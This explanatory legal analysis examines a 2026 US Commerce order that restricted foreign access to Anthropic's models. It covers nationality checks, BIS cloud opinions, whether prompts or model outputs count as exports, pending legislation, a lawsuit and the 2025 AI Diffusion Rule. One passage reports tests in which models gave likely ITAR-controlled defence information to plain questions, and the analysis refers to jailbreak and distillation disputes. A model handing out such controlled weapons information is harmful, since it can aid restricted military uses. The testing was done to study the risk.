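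European law treats biometric data as a special category. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes the technology lawyer Tanya Chib, who observes that consent is valid under that law only if refusing it does the user no harm. Under a nationality rule, users who refused would lose access to the model, so a developer could hardly rely on consent in Europe.

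### An illustrative error rate

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A developer has 1,000,000 accounts in the United States, and 4 per cent of them belong to foreign persons. Its check misses 2 per cent of the foreign persons and wrongly refuses 3 per cent of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign persons | 40,000 | 800 | 39,200 |
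| Everyone else | 960,000 | 931,200 | 28,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 932,000 | 68,000 |

About 42 per cent of the users this check turns away are entitled to the model, even though most people would call it a good check. If each of their 28,800 appeals took 15 minutes to review, 45 full-time reviewers would need four weeks to finish, which is longer than the June order lasted. The initial checks would be quicker. At an assumed $2 each, they would cost $2 million, which a large developer could afford but a small one might not.

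If use of a hosted model counts as an export, which is in dispute, each of the 800 has received at least one export without a licence. A careful check would be no defence to a civil fine, because BIS need not prove fault. At the current maximum of $374,474 per violation, one violation each would expose the developer to fines of about $300 million, and ten each to about $3 billion. BIS would be unlikely to seek fines close to these amounts from a company that had tried hard to comply, but the developer would be relying on BIS's leniency.

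Testing the check could even make the developer's position more awkward, because the developer would then know that roughly one foreign person in fifty passes, but not which accounts are theirs. A cautious lawyer might worry that a measured error rate comes close to "knowledge" as BIS defines it.

Suppose a stricter check missed only 0.5 per cent of foreign persons but wrongly refused 8 per cent of other users. The developer would admit 200 foreign persons instead of 800, but it would cut off 76,800 lawful users instead of 28,800. It could be certain of avoiding violations only by refusing everyone. As long as the law guarantees no credit for a reasonable check, a nationality rule gives a cautious company a reason to shut off access for all users.

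The errors would also follow a pattern. The check would wrongly refuse many citizens without passports and refugees with unfamiliar papers. Those it missed would include the users who had worked hardest to deceive it. Foreign military intelligence, which the order was meant to stop, can obtain false documents or pay an American to open an account.

### The developer's own staff

A developer can identify its foreign employees far more easily than its foreign users, since it knows them by name and often sponsored their visas, but it also needs them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the security problems that worry the government. In the longer term, he expects such controls to make it very difficult for US developers to recruit foreign talent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider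 (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had generally exempted deemed exports from its controls on emerging technology because it was concerned about the effect on business in the United States. The June 12 order contained no such exemption.

US employment law limits how an employer can respond. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or dismiss people. This ban protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders. BIS borrows part of its definition of a foreign person from the same provision, so anyone the export rules count as foreign falls outside this particular protection. An employer without a licence may therefore keep a researcher on a work visa away from a controlled model.

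An employer may not reserve a job for US citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The EAR do not require it, because they let green-card holders and refugees receive controlled technology on the same terms as citizens. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also forbids discrimination by national origin, including against workers on visas. An employer that rejected a green-card holder for being born in China would break the law, and the rejection would not help it comply with the EAR.

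Employers need to be careful even in how they ask about citizenship or immigration status. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case. The department had found that the company combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and required green-card holders to produce foreign passports. A safer procedure is to ask everyone in a relevant job the same question about status and keep the answers separate from the right-to-work forms.

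### What developers' own programmes check

The leading developers already restrict who can use their models, mostly by asking about organisations and purposes. Anthropic's regional policy excludes people and businesses in places it does not support, including China and Russia, as well as companies elsewhere controlled by owners in those places, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes. The restriction on companies is older than the export order. It had applied since 2025, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out when Russian outlets presented it as new in November 2026. The 2025 version covered companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

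This rule allows a Chinese citizen at a Canadian-owned firm in Toronto to use Claude at work but not an American at a Chinese-owned firm in California. A rule based on citizenship would block the first person and allow the second.

Anthropic may not always apply the policy as written. Its list of supported regions contains no rule about nationality, but in October 2026 several users complained that it had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes one who lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa and had paid for a subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic had not commented. The complaints come only from people who chose to post them, so they don't show how many Russians passed the check. Some users with Chinese passports did pass. A plausible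 explanation is that Anthropic's systems treat the passport as a sign of where the user lives, and so unintentionally ban some users because of their nationality.

Anthropic selects the organisations that can use its most capable models, as it did for Project Glasswing. When officials objected to one of these organisations, the South Korean telecommunications firm, they were concerned about its suspected ties to China rather than its employees' nationalities. In November 2026 Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 5.2 to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 and aims to give stronger tools to people doing defensive work, also admits individuals. They verify their identity, while businesses can request access for a whole team.

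None of these programmes uses US citizenship to decide who is eligible. A government could restrict access by location, ownership or citizenship, and each would require a provider to do quite different things.

| Rule based on | Evidence a provider can use | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address, payment country, phone number | VPNs; residents who are travelling |
| Headquarters or ownership | Company registers, ownership declarations, contracts | Shell companies; hidden owners; individuals with personal accounts |
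| Citizenship or residence status | Passport, green card, employer's certificate | Missing or false documents; shared and borrowed accounts |

A developer can apply a location rule within hours because it already has the location data, though anyone with a VPN can get round the rule. An ownership rule takes longer because someone has to trace who controls each customer. But a developer has far fewer business customers than individual users, and it can require them by contract to disclose their owners. An ownership rule works badly for consumer accounts, where a rival can pose as thousands of unconnected individuals.

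Citizenship rules work fairly well in a laboratory, where the employer knows everyone who enters. On a public service, they require documents from every American user to identify a small minority of foreigners. They are also poorly suited to the stated danger. An ownership check might expose a front company for a foreign intelligence service, but a citizenship check would shut out the nurse in the Texas example and admit any American working for that intelligence service.

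## Is using a hosted AI model from abroad an "export" in law?

Anthropic needed to know its users' nationalities in June 2026 only because Commerce treated their use of the models as an export. Sending a prompt to a model on a US server is probably not an export under the explanations BIS has published since 2009, whether the user is in Toronto or Boston. The model's answer can be an export if it contains technical information that the rules cover. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights is probably an export.

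No court appears to have decided these questions for AI models. Commerce has not published its legal reasoning, so outside lawyers have supplied most of the arguments for and against its position. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control laws to target the mere usage of AI models. When Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, he evidently still thought that an engineer's use of the model could be an export. As Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the second letter waived the licence requirement for listed companies' foreign employees in terms that included "deemed exports and reexports".

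### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which is part of ECRA. Either provision would be enough if it covered what he ordered.

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can require a licence for "specific" exports, reexports or in-country transfers only if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries or support their military equipment. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those in two further groups, which include Iran and North Korea. The rule covers these services wherever they operate, but BIS defines them as intelligence or reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces or national guard, which excludes users such as a Canadian law firm or a British hospital.

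The order covered both of them anyway, so the government has to rely on the risk of diversion. A Russian officer could use a front company in Canada or disguise a network address, and Anthropic might not notice. On that view, every foreign account is a possible route to Russian military intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the risk in public reports of the models' offensive abilities, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

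The diversion argument has some force for Fable 5, which almost anyone could sign up to use, but much less for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to chosen partners. The argument also leaves the word "specific" and the list of countries with little meaning. If a seller's inability to rule out a disguised buyer were enough, BIS could use the same clause to stop all foreign sales of an ordinary laptop.

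Section 4817, which Congress wrote for "emerging and foundational" technologies that existing controls had missed, has a different problem. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, the Secretary may impose interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress expected letters like Lutnick's. But the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires several departments to weigh foreign progress and the likely effect on US developers, and requires a period for public comment.

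Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the law did not require an interagency review before the order. His claim is hard to reconcile with the statute's text unless the government had identified frontier models earlier, and Commerce has not pointed to such a decision. The government could reply that interim controls are for emergencies, when there is no time for public comment. That is a sensible reason to have the power, but Congress granted it for technology that has already been through the process.

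Under the section, the Secretary must also consider which countries face export restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what, when setting the level of control. The section does not forbid a worldwide control, but one rule for every foreigner is an odd result of considering those factors.

BIS also had a type of control that does not depend on an export. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) imposed licence requirements on "specific activities of U.S. persons" connected with certain military-intelligence end uses. A control on activities suits an online service better than a control on shipments. Lutnick did not rely on the 2021 rule, which would have supported a ban on helping foreign military intelligence rather than a ban on serving foreigners.

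### What reaches the user

Both powers Lutnick cited cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers of an item. The requirement of an item is fairly easy to meet. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item in the United States, so software and weights on a US server are within BIS's jurisdiction even if no list mentions them. Mayer Brown raises a doubt about the word "model". Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and Lutnick did not identify what the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. BIS's definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. A court could probably resolve this doubt by reading "model" as the weights and software that make it up.

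It is much harder to show that a user receives any of this. For a user abroad, the test in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* is whether Anthropic sent an item out of the United States "in any manner". For a foreign user inside the country, the test is whether there was a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting a foreign person inspect something is a release only if the inspection "reveals" technology or source code. BIS wrote in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say "actually" or "substantively" reveals, but BIS declined because it thought the meaning was already clear.

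A Fable 5 customer did not have even potential access, in the ordinary sense, to the weights. An employee with an unused password to a technical database could open it at any time, while a customer would have to break into Anthropic's servers to get the weights.

In the same document, BIS wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", except for help with missiles or chemical and biological weapons, and servicing items involved in a violation. But BIS added that it regulates transfers of technology and software whether or not they accompany a service, which government lawyers could use. To win the argument, Anthropic therefore has to show that no technology or software reached the customer, rather than just call its product a service.

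The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, so a US company can give a foreign colleague in Boston a complete working copy of many programs without making a deemed export. Harvard Law Review compares this with using a hosted AI model. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat that possibility as a release of the source code. It would be strange to treat typing questions into a program on somebody else's computer more strictly than handing over a working copy. The comparison is persuasive for users in the United States but does not help those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

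The government might treat an API key as "access information", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) term for passwords and the like, which can need the same permission as whatever they unlock. Under a rule from BIS (2023), this applies to object code as well as source code. But an API key only lets its holder submit prompts and receive answers, without unlocking the model's files.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

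BIS has applied these principles to remote computing in three advisory opinions, all of them older than the current AI industry.

The first, from January 2009, concerned customers who rented computing power over the internet to store data or run programs. BIS decided that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. It would need to consider export rules if it sent customers controlled software or unpublished manuals, and it would need a licence to knowingly help with certain weapons programmes.

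According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS concluded in a January 2011 opinion that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT administrators, and that the cloud user is generally responsible for compliance. The opinion is of limited use to Anthropic because it concerned customers' technology passing through a provider's systems, whereas an AI developer owns its model weights.

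The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the BIS opinion closest to hosted AI. It concerned a company that planned an online shop where foreign customers would use all of a program's features on a server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that the user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". It reached the same conclusion even for some foreign government users of restricted encryption software. Chatbots exchange data with users in almost exactly this way, but BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain when.

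DeButts (2014) thought the three opinions together gave a complete account of how cloud providers could serve foreigners without export authorisation. Companies relied on them widely, according to Mayer Brown. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three about two weeks before the June order.

They are good evidence of how BIS understood its rules, but they don't guarantee anything to an AI developer. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations, and the facts here are different. The 2009 provider could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, can monitor the conversation and sends back text its own system composed. This difference matters for the answers but much less for the weights, which stay on the server just as the software did in 2014.

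### Distillation as a kind of release

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The government might argue that if a rival can obtain much of a model's ability this way, keeping the weights in the United States makes little difference. Anthropic has often complained that companies such as DeepSeek distil its models.

The loss to the developer is real, but it doesn't fit BIS's definition well. The answers do not reveal the model's weights, architecture or training code, and a rival that trains on them ends up with different weights that reproduce some of the original's behaviour. Until somebody has collected the answers and trained on them, the transfer is only potential, and BIS excluded potential access from that definition in 2016.

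The argument would be stronger against a company caught collecting millions of answers, which together might count as information for developing a competing model. That could justify a control on bulk collection or on particular laboratories. But the order also covered users such as a lawyer in Toronto who asks for twenty contract summaries and receives nothing comparable.

### Answers as controlled technology

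The other reply does not depend on whether the model moved. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers may be exports, because export law defines technology by what the information is for, regardless of who or what wrote it. If an engineer needs a licence to email instructions for making a controlled radar component, it is hard to see why a model should be able to send the same instructions without one.

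Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the case most fully. It reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The institute worked with an expert in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports. Every model answered straightforward questions, without any jailbreak, with information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category of defence equipment. Nobody built the items to check that the information was right. The tests concerned ITAR data, so they support the same conclusion about BIS's rules only by analogy.

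Under this theory, release is easy to show because the user reads the answer. The theory is also consistent with the 2014 opinion's remark about technology. It is harder to say who made the export. Just Security argues that it must be the developer, who controls access to the system, and that a user's trick would not excuse the developer from civil liability.

BIS took a different view in 2009 of data that customers generated with rented computers. It said the customer got the primary benefit, so the provider was not the exporter unless it was acting as the customer's agent. It also said a customer outside the United States could not be the exporter, which seems to leave some exports with no exporter. But those customers were processing their own data on the provider's machines. Just Security's view is more natural when Anthropic's model writes the instructions itself.

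The theory still covers only some of a model's answers. Under BIS's rules, information that does not meet the definition of technology is outside the EAR, so a poem or a summary of a lease needs no licence. The definition is broad, and an "is informed" letter can cover technology that is not on any list, such as unpublished instructions for making a fairly ordinary machine. But as Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items they might help somebody make.

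The government needs a further argument to justify banning all foreign use because of dangerous answers. Rozenshtein describes a prophylactic argument that Commerce may block access altogether if Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably stop those answers. The legal case therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. It also has to overcome BIS's statement about potential access, because the answers in question have not yet been generated.

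A narrower order, requiring a licence only for answers that contain, say, working attack code, could have much the same effect in practice. Just Security explains that a developer cannot reliably classify answers as its model produces them. The same information might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, require one for a South African in the United States, and be off limits to a Russian in Russia. An expert may need hours to decide whether the information is controlled at all. The developer might therefore still shut out all foreigners to be safe, though the government would have a better legal argument for this order than for the one it issued.

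### Published software and informational materials

BIS does not regulate published technology or software. Harvard Law Review seems too generous in calling this exclusion, in section 734.7 of the EAR, "a plausible out" for Anthropic because the models were widely disseminated. Technology or software counts as published only if people can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Anyone could use Fable 5 after its launch, but no customer could copy it or pass it on, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public at all.

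The exclusion would protect a developer that posted its weights online for anyone to download. This result is rather perverse, since that developer gives up all control over its model, while a developer that keeps its model behind filters remains exposed to a licence requirement.

The exclusion for published information applies separately to each part of a model's answer. If a model repeats a passage from a public textbook, that information is already published. Just Security argues that a reply to one user is not published merely because anyone can use the model, and that a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that have never appeared anywhere.

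A separate limit comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. Its Berman Amendment prevents the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the EAR lack. That is true of section 744.22, but Congress copied the limit into section 4817. According to PolicyRisk's text, the Secretary may not use section 4817 to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", where the Berman Amendment appears. If models or their answers are informational materials, Lutnick's second ground fails but his first survives.

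It is uncertain whether a hosted model's answers qualify for the exception to US sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control applies that exception to material that already exists, and an answer does not exist until a user asks for it. The model exists beforehand, but the user never receives it.

IEEPA might suit hosted AI better than the EAR, because it covers "transactions" more generally, and Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. But an order under IEEPA would be directly subject to the Berman Amendment, and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

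### An engineer, a lawyer and a scientist

Suppose a letter like that of June 12 were in force again.

If an Indian engineer on a work visa handles the model's weights at the developer's office in San Francisco, that is probably a deemed export to India. BIS classified weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091, and the engineer has received the weights themselves. The developer could argue that weights are more like object code, which falls outside the deemed-export rule, because only a machine can use them, but it would have to overcome BIS's own classification.

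The result depends on what the engineer actually does. An engineer who has permission to open the file but never does has had only potential access. One who only chats with the model through an internal tool is in nearly the same position as an ordinary customer, although Just Security notes that internal versions may lack safeguards and so may be more likely to produce controlled information.

A Canadian lawyer in Toronto asks the model to summarise a contract. This request cannot be a deemed export, which happens only inside the United States, so the government would have to show that Anthropic sent an item across the border. The weights did not move, and under the 2014 opinion, using software remotely does not export it. The summary did cross the border, but it is not technology. If the model instead gave the lawyer unpublished instructions for building a controlled pump, that answer could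 be an export to Canada. The government would then also have to explain how a request from Toronto created a risk involving the military intelligence of China, Russia or another listed country.

A French scientist on a work visa in Boston sends the same request for a contract summary to a server in Virginia. Nothing leaves the country, so the government can rely only on the deemed-export rule. That rule requires a release of technology or source code, and the scientist has seen neither, which makes this the hardest of the three cases for the government. But if the scientist asked for the pump instructions instead, the reply could count as a written exchange of technology, and so as a deemed export to France.

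### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives has passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would fill most of this gap by adding "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

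| User | Under the present rules | If the bill became law and the Secretary found a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer handling weights in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export | Still a deemed export; also remote access if the weights are on a server elsewhere |
| Canadian sending prompts from Toronto | Probably not an export, unless an answer contains technology | Remote access |
| French citizen sending prompts in Boston | Probably not a deemed export, unless an answer contains technology | Remote access, because the user is a foreign person away from the server |

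The bill would restrict access only if Commerce wrote rules or imposed licence requirements. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. The definition covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A developer might therefore argue that the definition excludes access it took reasonable care to prevent, but the bill doesn't make clear whether those words refer to the developer's fault or the user's.

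The bill amends ten sections of ECRA but not section 4817, so an interim control on emerging technology would still cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Commerce would have to rely on its general powers to control remote access.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

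Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is useful evidence, particularly because the House voted five months before the Anthropic order and so was not reacting to it. But it is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber cannot change the meaning of a law Congress passed in 2018.

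### Legion's lawsuit and the limits on review

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, took the question to court. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it sued the federal government in Washington, asking the court to vacate the order and saying it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic is not a party to the suit.

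MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order goes beyond both ECRA and IEEPA. According to Harvard Law Review, the complaint also disputes that cloud access is a release and argues that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case appears to be public. A court may now find that it has no order left to vacate. Legion could reply that a defendant should not escape judgment by stopping voluntarily if it can start again, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose licensing.

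Legion would have a difficult case even if an order were in force. Justia's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) shows that ECRA's exemption from general administrative law covers sections 701 to 706 of Title 5, the usual basis for asking a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. Legion therefore cannot win under those sections by showing that Commerce ignored evidence or abandoned its cloud opinions without explanation. It has to argue that Lutnick exceeded his legal powers or violated the Constitution. Courts can hear such claims without the general statute, but they usually require a clear violation.

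For this kind of claim, an argument about the meaning of "release" is less certain than one based on section 4817. The requirement in section 4817 to identify a technology first is in the statute, and a judge can compare it with what the government did. The word "release" is also in the statute, in ECRA's definition of an export, so Legion can argue that Lutnick stretched the statute as well as the regulation. But the detailed test that favours Legion, under which potential access is not enough, comes from BIS's regulation and its explanation of it, and a judge may let BIS reinterpret those.

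The exemption does not cover the procedure for civil penalties. A developer could therefore keep serving foreigners, wait for Commerce to seek a fine, and dispute the meaning of "export" at the hearing. In the meantime, it would risk a separate penalty for each violation. It would also risk criminal prosecution, because it had read the letter and defied it.

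## What routes to permission have BIS rules offered for AI models, and which remain?

A developer that wants to avoid a dispute over the meaning of "export" in a penalty hearing needs permission from BIS or a rule that makes permission unnecessary. BIS has written only one general control for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but let companies based in the United States and 18 friendly places receive them without one. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it, including the listing for weights, on November 19, 2026.

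A developer can now apply for an individual licence, ask BIS for a classification or an opinion, or negotiate as Anthropic did. None of these would have kept Fable 5 available to foreigners on the evening of June 12.

### What the 2025 rule controlled

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before the Biden administration left office. Most of the rule concerns chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS defined a parameter as any value learned during training, so the entry covered weights. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence.

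BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability because the two rise together fairly reliably. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. The control therefore covered no existing model when it appeared.

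BIS also explained how to count training operations. In its example of a very simple network with N parameters, each piece of training data takes 6N operations: 2N to run the data through the network and 4N to work out the corrections. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. As a rough guide, a language model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is below it. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data does not.

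Another counting rule applied if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to add to the model's total the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it. Suppose a small model needs only 3 × 10²⁵ operations of its own, but a fifth of them use unpublished text from a closed model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 could cover the small model. The rule let BIS control distilled models without treating a chatbot's answers as exports.

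The control also covered some weights made abroad. If a laboratory in Paris trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, BIS had jurisdiction over the weights wherever the laboratory sent them, even if they were later fine-tuned on other hardware.

BIS added a warning for cloud companies in the United States. A provider that trained a covered model for the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian group had to consider whether the subsidiary would send the weights to its parent. If so, the provider risked liability for aiding a violation.

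### Open models and closed models built on them

BIS exempted every model whose weights the developer had published. It judged that for now the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model above the threshold.

The rule also exempted some closed models, since there is little reason to steal weights weaker than those available free. BIS would determine how many operations a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most advanced open model on a range of common benchmarks, and the rule did not control closed models trained with fewer. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, despite exceeding the original threshold. Each strong open release could therefore exempt more closed models without any change to the regulation.

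This is only a rough test of danger. A developer with unusually efficient secret methods might build a closed model much stronger than any open one and still qualify for the exemption. An average of common benchmarks can also hide a single exceptional skill, such as the hacking ability that worried officials in June 2026.

A developer could apply the exemption itself by relying on BIS's guidance or on technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, if they had published any. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model.

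BIS set a separate test for companies that trained an open model further and kept the result private. The resulting model was uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. Perkins Coie takes the percentage to mean a share of total training. The table applies that reading to four hypothetical models, with all amounts in units of 10²⁵ operations.

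| Open model's training | Added training | Total | 25 per cent of total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 2.75 | Not controlled |
| 9 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 3.13 | Controlled |
| 30 | 6 | 36 | 9 | Not controlled |
| 30 | 12 | 42 | 10.5 | Controlled |

On this reading, a company could add up to a third of the open model's original training before it needed to worry. The fixed figure would never matter, because 4E091 applied only when the total reached 10²⁶, and a quarter of that is already 2.5 × 10²⁵. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which would make no difference either.)

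If the limit never applies, the drafters may have meant something else. The entry has two notes numbered 2. Perkins Coie's reading assumes BIS meant the one that defines "operations", but the other contains the comparison with the best open model. If BIS meant that one, the percentage applies to the number of operations needed to match the best open model. Suppose that number is 9 × 10²⁵, and a company adds 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model that also took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. On Perkins Coie's reading, the limit is about 2.9 × 10²⁵ and the result needs no licence. On the other reading, the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵ and the result needs one. A careful company would have asked BIS which reading was correct.

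### Who could receive weights without a licence

For weights, the rule's main route to permission was a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was the only exception available for 4E091. According to the text in the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the eCFR being the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, a transfer of weights had to meet three conditions:

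- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a listed destination.
- The recipient was not located in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.
- The facility storing the weights met BIS's security standards.

The list had 19 destinations. Two were in North America (the United States and Canada), five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand), and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list.

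Eligibility depended more on where a company had its headquarters than on where its data centre was. A Canadian company could therefore receive weights at its data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company could not receive them even at its own data centre in Canada. The rule was less clear about a company with its headquarters in Dublin and a parent in the Gulf. Such a company seems to qualify because the regulation uses the word "or", but BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that a parent based outside the listed countries disqualifies it.

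According to Perkins Coie, the security standards cover baseline protection for chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and the vetting and conduct of staff. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet them, eight months longer than they had for the rest of the rule. An exporter of weights did not have to apply to BIS or collect the signed certificate that chip exporters needed from their customers.

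AIA was a generous exception but not a safe harbour. Under BIS's *License Exceptions*, anyone who uses an exception certifies that its conditions have been met. If the foreign data centre turned out not to meet the standards, the developer would have exported without a licence. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds.

Transfers that did not qualify needed a licence. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the listed destinations, on the grounds that a single leak could be copied without limit and never reversed. For recipients inside them, BIS contradicted itself when explaining the rule. In one passage it applied a presumption of denial to every application for weights, and in another it promised a presumption of approval for listed destinations. The regulation itself contains only the presumption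 of denial for recipients based outside those destinations. The contradiction would have mattered mainly to an allied company whose storage was not secure enough for AIA.

The BIS licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a listed destination. The United States was on the list, so an Indian or Chinese engineer employed permanently by Anthropic in San Francisco could have worked with the weights without a licence, because the exclusion depended on the employer and not on nationality. It did not allow anybody to send the weights to India or China.

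### Hosted access in the 2025 rule

BIS designed the control around where the weights were stored. It expected people everywhere to keep using advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions".

A bank in Mumbai that wanted to use a covered US model, for example, could not expect a licence to hold the weights. But the developer could store them in an American cloud company's secure data centre in India under AIA, and the bank could use the model through an API. BIS acknowledged that US developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service.

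In January 2025, BIS saw hosted access as the way to spread the benefits of advanced models while keeping the weights safe. The words "no new restrictions" do not rule out older restrictions on some hosted use. But it would be odd for BIS to recommend APIs if it believed that every foreign prompt was already an export. The rule is therefore further evidence, more recent than the cloud opinions of 2009 to 2014, that Commerce changed its position in June 2026.

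### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it was starting to rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it, and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

This announcement was not a repeal, although many accounts treat it as one, and a listed control on model weights still existed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The eCFR's *Regional stability* shows that on June 8, 2026, four days before the order, the regulations still contained the worldwide licence requirement for 4E091, the exclusion for employees and the presumption of denial. AIA was still in the regulations on August 7. Mayer Brown correctly described the position in June as a "non-enforcement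 policy".

A developer that sent covered weights to an Indian company in June 2026 would therefore have broken a regulation that BIS had promised not to enforce. The promise made a penalty very unlikely, but it was not a licence, and BIS could have withdrawn it far more easily than it could have reissued a repealed rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear throughout this period which parts of the rule were still valid.

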